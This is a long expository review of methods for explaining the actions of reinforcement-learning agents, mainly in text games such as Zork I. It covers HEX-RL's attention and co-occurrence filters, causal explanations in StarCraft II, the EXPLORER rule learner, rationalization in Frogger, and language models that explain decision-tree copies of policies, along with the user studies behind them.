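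Research on graph networks suggests the same. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) states that no earlier work had studied the use of attention in networks of this type to find out which links in a graph mattered. Its method traces how information passes from node to node through the layers, and its experiments compare this with averaging the attention weights. HEX-RL's explanations rely on *β*, which the agent computes after the mixing, rather than on the weights inside its graph attention networks.

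The dispute also led researchers to try to improve attention-based explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, such as forcing the weights to concentrate on a few inputs or accounting for the size of the vectors they multiply. Vector size matters for HEX-RL because a large weight on a vector of tiny numbers adds almost nothing to *v*. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points to a simpler fix from Serrano and Smith's results, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which predicts importance better than the weight alone.

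*Order in the Court* also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods already measure an input's effect on the output. The question is a fair one for HEX-RL, since its sentence templates would work with any ranking of the facts. One reason to use attention is that the network already computes it. Another option is to keep attention but check it, as *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does for a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. That paper treats the attention weights on sentences as a partial explanation and examines how the predictions change when the top-weighted sentences are removed. Peng and colleagues report no such check for HEX-RL.

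### The route around the weights

HEX-RL's equations raise a further problem that would remain even if attention weights were faithful in general. In the last equation, *v* = *q* + Σⱼ *β*ⱼ ⊙ *y*ⱼ, the weights *β* apply only to the *y*ⱼ terms. The vector *q*, which contains the text and the full knowledge graph, is added to *v* directly.

The weights in *β* always add up to 1, so they show how the sub-graphs compare with each other but not how much they matter together. Suppose that at one position *q* is 5.0, the four sub-graphs have the values 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and their weights are the 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 from the earlier example. The weighted sum is about 0.14, so *v* is 5.14. All four sub-graphs together supply less than 3% of the result, even though the first has a weight of 0.61. With equal weights, *v* would be 5.08. These numbers are invented, and in a trained HEX-RL the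 sub-graphs may contribute far more. Peng and colleagues don't report how large *q* and the weighted sum are, so we can't tell from a high weight whether a fact had much influence.

The same fact can also reach the policy in several ways. When HEX-RL takes the egg, the egg is in the room description, the full graph and at least one sub-graph, but *β* covers only the sub-graphs. A test that removes a cited fact would have to remove it everywhere it appears. The graph mask also limits the action, because the agent can type "take egg" only if the egg is in the full graph. This is true whatever the weights are, but it applies equally to every other object in the graph, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose the egg.

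The direct route also carries the agent's memory. Peng and colleagues define the sub-graphs as containing what the agent extracted at the current step, while the full graph goes back to the start of the game. (Their diagram is less strict, since its location sub-graph includes neighbouring places that the current description doesn't mention.) Suppose an agent in the forest walks back to the white house because it saw a lantern there twenty turns ago. The lantern's position would be in the full graph and could influence the choice through *g*, but it wouldn't be in any of the sub-graphs from which HEX-RL picks its facts. The immediate explanation would therefore have to cite something in the forest.

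## How can an explanation cover a whole sequence of actions?

When HEX-RL climbs the tree in *Zork I*, its immediate explanation is that it is on the forest path and the trees there are interactable. Peng and colleagues print a second, temporally extended explanation under this one: "Agent needs this action to: take egg at Up a tree". This accounts for the climb by a later step rather than by facts about the forest path.

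To produce such explanations, the trained agent plays the game 300 times and saves every step, including the text it read, its command, its knowledge graph, the score and the critic value. To explain a step, HEX-RL takes the steps that came later in the saved games and puts them through three filters:

- The Bayesian filter keeps a later step if the agent seldom got to it without the step that needs explaining.
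- The language-model filter keeps a later step if a human player would be likely to type the same command.
- The semantic filter keeps a later step if it shares an object or a place with the step that needs explaining, or if it matters for the score.

The steps that pass all three make up the explanation. To explain a whole game, HEX-RL works backwards from the goal to find the most likely chain of steps that led there.

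### Counting steps that occur together

Call the step that needs explaining *A* and a later step *B*. Each step consists of the text on the screen, the knowledge graph at that moment and the command. The Bayesian filter computes the probability that *A* occurred, given that *B* did:

*P*(*A* | *B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) × *C*(*A*) / *C*(*B*)

Here *C* is the number of times a step occurs in the saved games. *P*(*B* | *A*) is itself a count, the number of games with both steps divided by *C*(*A*), so *C*(*A*) cancels out:

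*P*(*A* | *B*) = *C*(*A* and *B*) / *C*(*B*)

Peng and colleagues call this training a Bayesian model, but it amounts to counting. The filter keeps *B* as a possible reason for *A* if the resulting probability is above 0.5. In their example, "take egg" is *A*, "open egg" is *B*, and the probability is 1, so HEX-RL gives opening the egg as the reason for taking it.

They don't print the counts behind this. The counts in the following table are invented, for an agent that plays *Zork I* 300 times.

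| Earlier step (A) | Later step (B) | Games with B | Games with both | P(A given B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take egg | open egg | 120 | 120 | 1 | kept |
| go round the north side of the house | open window | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | dropped |
| open mailbox | open egg | 120 | 120 | 1 | kept |
| open mailbox | open window | 200 | 200 | 1 | kept |

The agent can't open the egg (*B*) without first taking it (*A*), so every game with the later step also has the earlier one, and *P*(*A* | *B*) is 1, as it should be. Reversing the calculation can give a different result. If the agent took the egg in 200 games and opened it in 120 of them, *P*(*B* | *A*) would be only 0.6.

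The window is at the back of the house, and the agent can reach it by several routes. Suppose that in 200 games it came round the north side 90 times, round the south side 70 times and through the forest clearing 40 times. These routes score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, so the filter drops all three, although the agent had to use one of them. If the agent had preferred the north side and gone that way in 150 games, that route would score 0.75 and the filter would keep it, even though the game itself would be the same.

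Opening the mailbox creates the opposite problem. This agent does it at the start of every game, so the action scores 1 with everything that happens later, even though it has nothing to do with the egg or the window.

### What the counts can show about dependence

Co-occurrence can show that one step doesn't depend on another. If the agent opens the window even once without having gone round the north side, then going round the north side isn't necessary. With a threshold of 0.5, however, a step that scores 0.75 still counts as necessary, even though the agent reached the later step without it in a quarter of the games.

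A low score can also come from how the filter defines a step. The knowledge graph grows throughout the game, so an agent that takes the egg before visiting the kitchen has a different graph from one that takes it afterwards. If two steps count as the same only when their graphs match, the filter would treat these as separate steps and split the count between them. Peng and colleagues don't specify how close the match has to be.

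A high score can't show that one step depends on another, as the mailbox illustrates. One fix is to compare the score with how often the agent takes the earlier step anyway. In the invented example, the agent takes the egg in 67% of all games but in 100% of the games where it opens the egg, which suggests a connection. For the mailbox, both figures are 100%. But both would also be 100% for the lamp, which is necessary in the cellar, if the agent had learned to take it every time. When the agent never skips a step, its games can't show what would happen without it.

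Rare steps make this worse. If the agent opens the egg in only one game out of 300, everything it did earlier in that game gets a score of 1/1. Peng and colleagues list no minimum count among their settings. The agents in their comparison seldom get far into a game, so the later steps that most need a long explanation may also be the rarest.

A better test would be to replay the game without the earlier step, such as "open mailbox", and check whether the later one, such as "open egg", still works. A researcher could do this in Jericho, which can restore a saved position. The test would settle most questions about what depends on what in the game, but Peng and colleagues don't report doing it.

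"The agent took the egg in order to open it" describes a real dependence between two actions in *Zork I*, but the prospect of opening the egg may not have influenced the agent's choice to take it. Taking the egg earns 5 points by itself, so an agent that has learned to maximize its score has a reason to take the egg even if it never opens it.

### A filter trained on human play

The language-model filter uses CALM (Contextual Action Language Model). *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) built it by further training GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 text games. CALM takes the last two observations and the command between them, and predicts what the player will type next. Its original purpose was to give a learning agent a short list of sensible commands to choose from. In the living room of *Zork I*, for example,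 CALM's suggestions include "move rug", which is the right move, but also "get rug", "turn on lantern" and "unlock case with key".

HEX-RL gives CALM the observation and command from the earlier step, followed by the observation from the later step, and collects 20 suggested commands. If the command the agent typed at the later step is among them, HEX-RL keeps that step. Peng and colleagues reason that if two steps are closely related, CALM should be able to predict the later one from the earlier one.

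One problem is that CALM learned from consecutive steps, while the two steps here may be dozens of turns apart. A description of a forest path followed immediately by one of a cellar is unlike anything in its training data. CALM may well ignore the earlier step and suggest whatever people usually do in a cellar. The filter would then check whether the later command is natural in its setting, without checking how it relates to the earlier step. This is a guess about how CALM behaves, and Peng and colleagues don't report a test of it.

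CALM's list also omits most valid commands. When Yao and colleagues tested it on walkthroughs of 28 Jericho games that were not in its training data, its top 15 suggestions contained only around 30% of the valid commands at each step. A command's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the step was unimportant. Commands such as "north", "take all" and "examine" make up much of the training data, so the filter probably favors them.

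Judging from its design, I think this filter mostly describes a human player rather than the agent. CALM has no access to HEX-RL's network and would make the same suggestions whichever agent had played. The filter can select only from steps that the agent took, but it selects them by human habits. Peng and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, hoping for more natural explanations.

Such a filter could make an agent look more sensible than it is. DRRN, for example, picked up a painting in the gallery and put it down on the next turn. A person would rarely do that, so the filter would tend to remove the step from an account of the game, even though it is the step an observer would most want explained.

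### Shared objects, places and rewards

A later step passes the semantic filter if it meets any one of four conditions:

- Both commands mention the same thing, as in "take egg" and "open egg".
- The knowledge graphs at the two steps have something in common, such as a lamp.
- Both steps happen in the same place, or the earlier step takes the player to the place where the later one happens.
- The step earns or loses points, or has a critic value far from zero.

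Some of these conditions are easy to meet. Peng and colleagues use the same symbol for the graphs in this filter as for the full knowledge graph, which keeps facts from the start of the game. If they mean the full graph, nearly any two steps in a game would have something in common, and the filter would remove almost nothing. Their lamp example refers to what the agent observes at each step, so they may have meant only the current facts.

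Two steps starting in the same place is also weak evidence that one explains the other. In the diagram of the filters, the action to be explained is going north from behind the house. Another step shown is going west from the same spot into the kitchen, which earns 10 points and so meets the conditions on both place and reward. But going north takes the player away from the kitchen window, so it can't be a way of getting in. The Bayesian or language-model filter would have to remove the step into the kitchen.

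The critic value is the only part of the three filters that comes directly from the agent's own estimates of reward. This makes it the best candidate for a link between the explanation and the agent's computation. However, a high critic value is only one of four alternative conditions, so a step can pass without it, and Peng and colleagues don't give the threshold for "high".

### The published explanations

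Peng and colleagues print four sequence explanations next to the transcripts from which HEX-RL made them. The explanations are shortened transcripts that keep the room descriptions and commands of the selected steps in their original order. The table lists only the commands. Unlike the sentence about the egg at the start of this section, the explanations contain no "needs this action to" or "because".

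| Game and goal | Commands in the transcript | Commands in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Zork I*, take the egg | east, east, north, up, take egg | up, take egg |
| *Library*, take the book | undo door with key, east, west, undo door, south, take all | undo door, south, take all |
| *Balances*, examine the pile | east, take inventory, west, east, west, east, examine book, examine furniture, west, north, examine pile | examine book, examine furniture, examine pile |
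| *Zork I*, open the window | go east, go south, go west, go west, go north, go north, go east, open window | open window |

They present the first three as successes. The egg explanation is the most convincing, because the player does have to climb the tree to reach the nest, but it leaves out the walk from the kitchen to the forest path.

The *Library* explanation correctly removes a pointless visit to the computer lab, but it also appears to omit the most important step, unlocking the door to the rare books room with the key. It begins when the door is already "unlocked but shut", so a reader would learn that the agent opened the door, went in and took the book, but not that it needed a key. The method is designed to find this kind of dependence, and the Bayesian filter ought to give it a high score. Perhaps the agent unlocked the door with differently worded commands in different games,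 which would split the count, or perhaps another filter removed the step. Peng and colleagues don't discuss the omission.

In *Balances*, the goal is to examine a pile of oats in a valley. The explanation keeps the steps where the agent inspects its spell book and some broken furniture, but drops the two moves that took it to the valley. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the player needs the book or the furniture to look at the oats. Searching the furniture earns 5 points, so the agent probably did it in many of its games. The search would then score highly with whatever came afterwards, like the invented mailbox. The reward would also get the search through the semantic filter.

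The printed transcript and explanation also don't quite match. In the transcript, the agent sees nothing special about the furniture, but in the explanation it finds a cedarwood box there. The explanation may include a step from a different game, or someone may have edited the texts, so the details of these examples may be unreliable.

All four transcripts are also short. The longest has 11 commands, and none includes the lamp, which Peng and colleagues use to motivate the method. They may have chosen short examples to fit the page, but the printed transcripts don't show HEX-RL connecting steps that are far apart.

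### When many routes lead to the same place

Peng and colleagues present only the window example as a failure. The agent wanders through the forest and around the house before opening the window, but the explanation includes only one step, opening the window. They blame the Bayesian filter. They say the player has to get to the north side of the house first, and there are too many routes for any one of them to score highly.

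This is broadly right, but the problem seems to go further. Earlier in the transcript, the agent reaches the back of the house from the clearing, without passing the north side. So the north side isn't necessary either, and in a sense the filter is correct to drop it. The agent just needed to get behind the house by some route. HEX-RL can't express this because its explanations consist of individual steps from the saved games.

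Grouping steps by their result might help. In the invented example, the three routes score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 separately. If the filter counted them all as "arrive behind the house", their combined score would be 200/200, or 1. Someone would still have to decide which results to group, and a poor choice could hide differences between the routes.

From reading examples, Peng and colleagues conclude that the quality of these explanations "appears to be inversely proportional" to the complexity of the game, as measured by its branching factor (roughly, the number of ways to continue from each point). They don't report a branching factor for any game or plot one against people's ratings, so the evidence supports the looser claim that HEX-RL tends to do badly where many routes lead to the same result. The counting rule gives good reason to expect this. The limitation is serious because players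 can reach most places in a large text game by more than one route.

### Explaining an action by what it makes possible

One version of the HEX-RL paper calls its sequence explanations "causal", while the conference version calls them "temporally extended". The second name fits better because the filters don't test for causation. Peng and colleagues say they were inspired by *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which starts from an explicit causal model.

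Madumal and colleagues use a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players put up buildings, train soldiers and attack each other. The agent has only four actions, and nine numbers, such as how many barracks it has, describe its situation. The researchers draw a graph by hand, with an arrow from each number to any other number it affects, and label each arrow with the action involved. For example, arrows labelled "train marine" run from the numbers of supply depots and barracks to the number of allied units. During the agent's training, they fit equations to these relations. In this example, the equation predicts how many units the agent will have after training a marine.

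The method explains an action by following the arrows from it to the rewards. The explanation gives the action's direct effects and the agent's final gain, and omits most of the steps between. The method can also explain why the agent didn't take an action. For example, the explanation for not building barracks is that building a supply depot was more desirable, since it would give the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This explanation comes from comparing the agent's one depot with the three that are best according to the equations.

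A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds to the explanation the later action that the current one makes possible. It starts from a pattern in psychology called an opportunity chain, in which *A* enables *B* and *B* causes *C*. For example, water from a storm enables somebody to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. Similarly, building barracks in StarCraft II enables the agent to train marines, and taking the lamp in *Zork I* enables the player to cross the cellar.

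The researchers first checked whether people explain agents in this way. They showed StarCraft II agents to 30 people and collected 240 written explanations. References to time, mostly to future actions, were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of its situation. This may overstate how naturally people look ahead, because each participant had to predict the agent's next action on the same page.

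The follow-up also identifies a serious flaw in the earlier method, whose equations model the game and so explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The follow-up therefore trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent's choices, and takes the reasons from the tests that lead to each action. A separate recurrent network learns from saved games which action is likely to come next in the causal chain. The resulting explanation might be that the agent trained a marine because it had fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that it did so to enable an attack that would destroy more enemy units and buildings.

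The decision tree makes the explanation more faithful to the agent, but only to the extent that the tree imitates the agent accurately. It predicted the agent's action 97% of the time in StarCraft II and 68% of the time in a simulated walking task. Even when a tree chooses the same action as a neural network, it can do so for different reasons.

### What the user studies found

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing. Three groups could ask why it did or didn't take an action, and the fourth got no explanations. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, for a maximum of 16.

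| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the two groups at the bottom of the table. The difference was useful but modest, at about two points, or one more correct prediction in eight. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so people without explanations learned very little from watching. The more detailed causal explanations weren't significantly better than no explanation, and no kind of explanation significantly affected how much people trusted the agent.

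The follow-up study had 90 participants and three scenarios built in StarCraft II: attacking an enemy, rescuing a missing unit, and building something together with the agent. Each participant completed all three, one without explanations, one with the earlier causal explanations, and one with the new explanations that name the enabled action. In the collaborative scenario, participants chose their own next action to support the agent instead of predicting what it would do. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers from 30 people answering four questions.

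| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Naming the enabled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaboration | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives the causal figure for the attack scenario as 53% in one place and 50% in another, but the test statistics it reports fit 53%.)

Explanations that name the enabled action were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but they were significantly better than the earlier causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario, where the difference was very large. The researchers do not settle why, but it may be that telling a partner what the agent is trying to make possible comes close to telling them what to do next. If so, these explanations help people work with an agent, but it is less clear that they help people understand it.

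These results are encouraging for explaining an action by what it enables, which is also the idea behind HEX-RL's sequence explanations. But they don't apply directly to HEX-RL, because the two methods identify dependences differently. In the StarCraft II work, a person drew the causal graph, so an action can appear as a reason only if someone drew an arrow from it. HEX-RL has no such graph and has to rely on counts, which saves a lot of labor but allows a habit like opening the mailbox to appear as a reason.

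Drawing a graph by hand would be hard for most text games. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* says this may become infeasible in larger domains, and its scenarios have only four or five actions, whereas *Zork I* has many millions of possible commands. A smaller graph may be feasible, such as the dependency graph that Ammanabrolu and colleagues drew for the opening of *Zork I*, in which the lamp leads to the cellar. With such a graph, an explanation could connect taking the lamp with the dark cellar even if the agent took the lamp in every saved game. The graph would not show whether the agent took it for that reason.

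## Can rules or a second model put the policy into words?

HEX-RL explains its actions by filling fixed templates with stored facts or steps from saved games. Researchers have also tried three other sources of wording: rules that the agent follows when it plays, reasons that human players gave aloud, and a language model given a simplified copy of the policy. Rules can be the most accurate, since the agent uses them to choose its commands, but they cover only part of its play. Human speech and language models can supply a sentence for almost any action, but it is harder to tell whether the sentence describes the agent. Of the three, only the work on rules was done in text games.

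### Learning rules from rewards

*EXPLORER* (Basu, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-game agent in which a neural network does most of the exploring and logical rules take over where the agent has already learned what earns points. Its main test was TextWorld Commonsense (TWC), a set of games in which the player tidies a house by putting each object where it belongs.

During a game, the agent records which objects the text mentions, what it typed and what reward followed. Afterwards it sorts its attempts at one kind of action, such as putting something in the fridge, by whether they earned a reward. Inductive logic programming, a method that searches for rules that fit examples, then looks for features that distinguish the rewarded objects from the others. If putting apples in the fridge earned a reward, the agent gets the rule that apples go in the fridge.

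This rule fails when the agent tries it on a rotten apple and gets no reward. The agent then adds an exception:

```
insert(X, fridge) <- apple(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) <- rotten(X).
```

Here *X* stands for any object and "ab" for abnormal. In plain English, the rule is "Put an apple in the fridge unless it is rotten." The "not" means only that the agent can't show the apple to be abnormal, so the agent treats an apple it knows little about as a good one. A fully accurate explanation of one such move would be "I put this in the fridge because it is an apple and I have no sign that it is rotten."

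A rule about apples is no help with an orange. EXPLORER therefore looks up each object in WordNet, a database that records what each thing is a kind of, and considers broader categories. A category that is too broad would send everything to the fridge, so the agent scores each candidate by its information gain:

gain = *t* × (log₂(*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *n*₁)) − log₂(*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *n*₀)))

Here, *p*₀ and *n*₀ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded attempts the rule covers before the agent adds the category, and *p*₁ and *n*₁ are the same counts afterwards. The factor *t* is the number of rewarded attempts the rule covers both before and after.

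Suppose 10 of the agent's 20 attempts to put things in the fridge earned a reward (these numbers are invented). "Dairy product" covers six of the rewarded attempts and no failures, so its gain is 6. "Food" covers all 10 rewarded attempts but also six failures, such as putting flour in the fridge, so its gain is only about 3.2. "Object" covers all 20 attempts and has a gain of 0. The agent chooses "dairy product", which leaves four rewarded attempts for other rules to cover.

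Several rules can apply at once, so each has a confidence score. The score is the share of the rule's uses that earned a reward. Generalized rules get up to one extra point, depending on how close the category is to the object in WordNet. In a printed sample, the rule that headgear goes on the hat rack scores 1.80, and the rule that dairy products go in the fridge scores 1.54.

### Moves without a rule

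When EXPLORER follows a rule, that rule faithfully explains the move, because the program that picks the action applies it. The program can also print its chain of reasoning in words, though Basu and colleagues don't test those printouts on readers.

A faithful rule can still be nonsensical. The same printed sample includes a rule, with a confidence of 0.60, that a "structure" goes in the fridge. If the agent acted on it, the accurate explanation would be "I put it in the fridge because it is a structure", which readers would find incoherent. The rules also don't explain the purpose of an action. They record which actions have earned points on which objects, so readers have to work out for themselves that milk belongs in the fridge because it goes off in a warm kitchen.

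The neural network chooses the action when no rule fits the situation, or when a generalized rule suggests a command that the game doesn't allow. In one game shown in the paper, a clean checked shirt goes in the wardrobe under a rule for clothing, but no rule covers sugar, so the network chooses where to put it. In cooking games with several rooms, the network also navigates to the kitchen before the rules are used. Basu and colleagues don't report how many moves come from each part, so it is unclear how much of the agent's play has a readable reason.

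The table gives the average share of the maximum score in TWC. The neural agent uses only the game's text. The version in the last column looks for categories up to three levels above an object in WordNet.

| Games | Neural agent | EXPLORER, no generalization | EXPLORER, generalized rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, easy | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Familiar objects, medium | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
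| Familiar objects, hard | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| New objects, easy | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| New objects, medium | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| New objects, hard | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The rules help a lot in the hard games, and generalizing them helps most with objects new to the agent. In the medium games, the plain neural agent scores higher. Basu and colleagues attribute the poor results on new objects in these games to new locations, such as a clothes drier in place of a clothes line, which WordNet's categories handle badly. In a separate set of cooking games, EXPLORER beat the neural agent at all four levels even without generalization (0.58 against 0.35 at the second level, for example). This is further evidence that an explainable agent need not play worse, at least in small games.

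These games suit rules unusually well. Most correct placements earn a reward straight away, a game lasts at most 50 steps, and the agent receives a list of allowed commands. In *Zork I*, by contrast, taking the lamp earns nothing. Basu and colleagues adjust the rewards so that their agent also learns useful preparations, such as opening the fridge. Even if that adjustment taught an agent to take the lamp, a rule of this form could express at most that lamps are worth taking, not that the player needs one in the dark cellar.

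Similar agents preceded EXPLORER, most of them also from IBM Research. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021) extract facts from the game's text and train a policy made of logical operators. In *LOA*, Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues (2021) present a web demonstration that displays the rules such agents learn. In *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) combine rule learning with a general-purpose parser that turns sentences into formal statements of their meaning. They report better results on new games than deep reinforcement learning.

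### Borrowing reasons from human players

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) instead give an agent the words that a person might use after making the same move. They call this rationalization and say that its output need not reflect how the agent decided. They argue that people often can't report their own reasons either and make up plausible ones when asked, yet listeners still learn something from the answer. An accurate explanation may also be of little use to a layperson, since for an agent with Q-values it could simply be that the action had the highest Q-value.

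Their game was *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, so none of their results come from text games. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud. Each player then matched the transcribed remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 action-reason pairs.

The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules for producing similar sentences in given situations, rather than training on them directly. They then used the grammar to generate a sentence for every possible move on three maps. An encoder-decoder network, a type developed for machine translation, learned to turn each move into its sentence. The encoder compresses the input into a list of numbers, and the decoder writes a sentence from those numbers, one word at a time.

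On moves held out of training, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar 78%, 69% and 80% of the time on the three maps. Always using the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. Ehsan and colleagues call the match rate accuracy, but it measures how well the network reproduced the grammar, not whether a sentence was accurate about an agent.

The network couldn't have described the agent's actual reasons, because its input contains nothing from inside the agent. The input is the move itself, plus the map and the frog's position before and after it. Two agents that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would get the same sentence. Because the input includes the result of the move, a rationalization could also cite something the agent had no way of knowing when it chose.

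To find out whether people liked the sentences, the researchers showed 53 adults videos of three robots that moved identically in a reskinned version of the game. One robot gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed only numbers. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot significantly higher than the other two. Some said it let them see what the robot was doing and why, while a few complained that it talked too much.

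Since neither of the other robots gave a reason, this is good evidence that people prefer some reason to none, but not that they prefer a rationalization to an accurate explanation. The participants' impression of seeing into the robot's mind is also a warning, because the sentences had no access to anything like a mind. (Ehsan and colleagues studied such perceptions in more detail in 2019.)

Applied to a text game, the method would probably produce its most persuasive explanations when the agent acts least sensibly. For example, a network trained on human players might produce the explanation "I was carrying too much" when DRRN drops its painting, since players do drop things for that reason. This explanation is invented, but nothing in the method would prevent the network from producing it.

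### Showing a language model a copy of the policy

A language model can also write fluent reasons, and it doesn't need a collection of human explanations for each game. The difficulty is getting it to describe a particular agent instead of what a reasonable agent would do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues developed one solution in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). It has three steps:

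1. They train a decision tree to imitate the policy. In the later papers, the training data includes situations that the tree itself gets into, so that it also learns what the policy would do after the tree's own mistakes.
2. To explain an action, they follow the tree's yes-or-no tests from the top down to that action. This path contains only the facts that the tree checked in that situation.
3. They translate the path into short statements and give them to a language model, together with the action, a description of the game and a few sample explanations. The model writes the explanation.

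Most of the experiments use a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Some agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, some explore every room first, and others follow a fixed route and ignore everything.

The path helps most when an agent's strategy is unusual. Zhang and colleagues picked situations where a rescuing agent and an exploring agent would make the same move. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of 20 cases with the path, and in none without it. Without the path, GPT-4 defaulted to the explanation that the agent was trying to rescue people, as most readers would. That default happened to be correct for rescuing agents, which explains why GPT-4 was right about 70% of them in such situations without the path.

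Even with the path, the details were often wrong. When an exploring agent was heading to a distant room, the explanations gave the right strategy 90% of the time but the right destination only 25%.

A simpler approach is to show the language model the agent's past moves and let it work out the pattern. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3 this way on seven physical-control tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. The models predicted the car's next action better than chance, but they did worse on more complex tasks, and adding more history stopped helping beyond a certain point. Lu and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet fully model an agent by inference alone. All three models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about what current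 models can do.

One side result should hold up better. The researchers had the models judge whether a proposed next action was right, then scored the judgments against both what the agent did and what a human reviewer thought made sense. The two scores differed because the agent sometimes acted illogically. So a language model that gets better at finding sensible reasons may still misdescribe an agent that doesn't act sensibly.

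### From a path to a sentence

The later Zhang paper prints a short path for *Pacman*, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The tree checked eight facts:

- There is food to the south, and none to the north or west.
- There is a wall to the east, and none to the north or west.
- There is no ghost to the south or west.

The action is to move south. A human expert wrote a sample explanation for the language model, which is that Pacman went south because there was food and no ghost that way, so it was a safe way to score.

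The tree could already be wrong at this point. Suppose the policy goes south whenever there is a wall to the east, and most such positions in the training data also had food to the south. The tree might learn to test for food instead. It would then choose the same action as the policy for a different reason, and the sentence about food would be false. Zhang and colleagues give an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action, but this check wouldn't catch the error because the two agree here.

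The wording can add further errors. The sentence uses only two or three of the eight facts, and nothing in the path marks those as the important ones. It also adds the idea of safety. The paper prints a full observation that matches this position on all eight facts, and in it the ghosts are frightened, so Pacman can eat them for extra points. If the policy did check for a ghost to the south, the check may have been for one to eat. The path doesn't include whether the ghosts were frightened, so even a careful expert couldn't have learned this from it.

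Answers to follow-up questions have the same limitation. In one printed conversation, a user asks why the medic didn't consider a victim in a nearby room. The language model replies that the information may have been missing from the observation, or that the medic may have left it out of its decision. Both guesses are reasonable, but the model has only the path for one situation, so it can't determine which is right.

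### How good are the copies?

Zhang and colleagues report that in the search-and-rescue game, their trees choose the same action as the original policy 83% to 96% of the time for agents that explore or rescue, and 100% of the time for the fixed route. The trees match the policy 78% of the time in *Pacman* and 75% in BabyAI, a game about walking to a given object. Roughly a quarter of an agent's moves in those two games would therefore have no explanation.

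The policies behind the accuracy tests were also hand-written programs. Zhang and colleagues chose them so that they could compare each explanation with a known strategy and goal, which is a sound approach. But a program that checks rooms for rubble in a set order is already much like a decision tree. A trained neural network may be harder to copy, in which case the explanations would probably be less accurate than these results suggest.

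### Invented facts and readers' preferences

The path also reduces hallucination, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Understanding Your Agent* reports that, across seven combinations of strategy and situation, 0% to 15% of explanations contained a hallucination when GPT-4 had the path, compared with 12% to 60% when it had only the current observation. For the agent on a fixed route, the rates were 5% with the path, 30% with the observation alone and 57% with a sample of the agent's past moves. The sample seems to have led GPT-4 to make more claims that it couldn't support.

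Each of the three papers includes a study in which people compared pairs of explanations. A "template" explanation states the path plainly, without a language model's rewording.

| Study | Participants | Path or template? | Path or sample moves? | Path or human expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, 2023 | 32 | Path | Not compared | No preference for the expert |
| Second paper, 2023 | 40 | Path | Path | No preference for the expert |
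| Third paper, 2025 | 29 | Path | No significant difference | Expert |

People consistently preferred the reworded path to the bare list of facts, so the language model makes explanations easier to understand. The early papers report that these explanations were as helpful as a human expert's, but participants in the latest study clearly preferred the expert's. Those participants also predicted the agent's next move much better with the path explanations than with none.

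Several participants in the 2025 study admitted that an explanation written from sample moves didn't fit the agent's strategy, but still liked it as much or more. They said it could be true of some other agent. This is a strong reason not to judge an explanation's accuracy by how much people like it.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, which their data suggest but don't settle. They found no significant connection between the explanations participants marked as false and those that were false, with an odds ratio of 1.62, where 1 means no connection. The standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, so participants could have been anywhere from hopeless to quite good at spotting hallucinations.

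### Training and checking the explainer

More recent methods try to test explanations as part of training the explainer. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write out the reasoning behind a decision when given only the earlier play, not the decision itself. Other language models then read the explanation and estimate how likely each possible decision is, and the explainer is rewarded when the true decision becomes more likely. Another network learns to predict these estimates and smooth out their errors. In StarCraft battles and two sets of exam-style questions, this method beat other ways of training an explainer by 1.9% to 18.2%.

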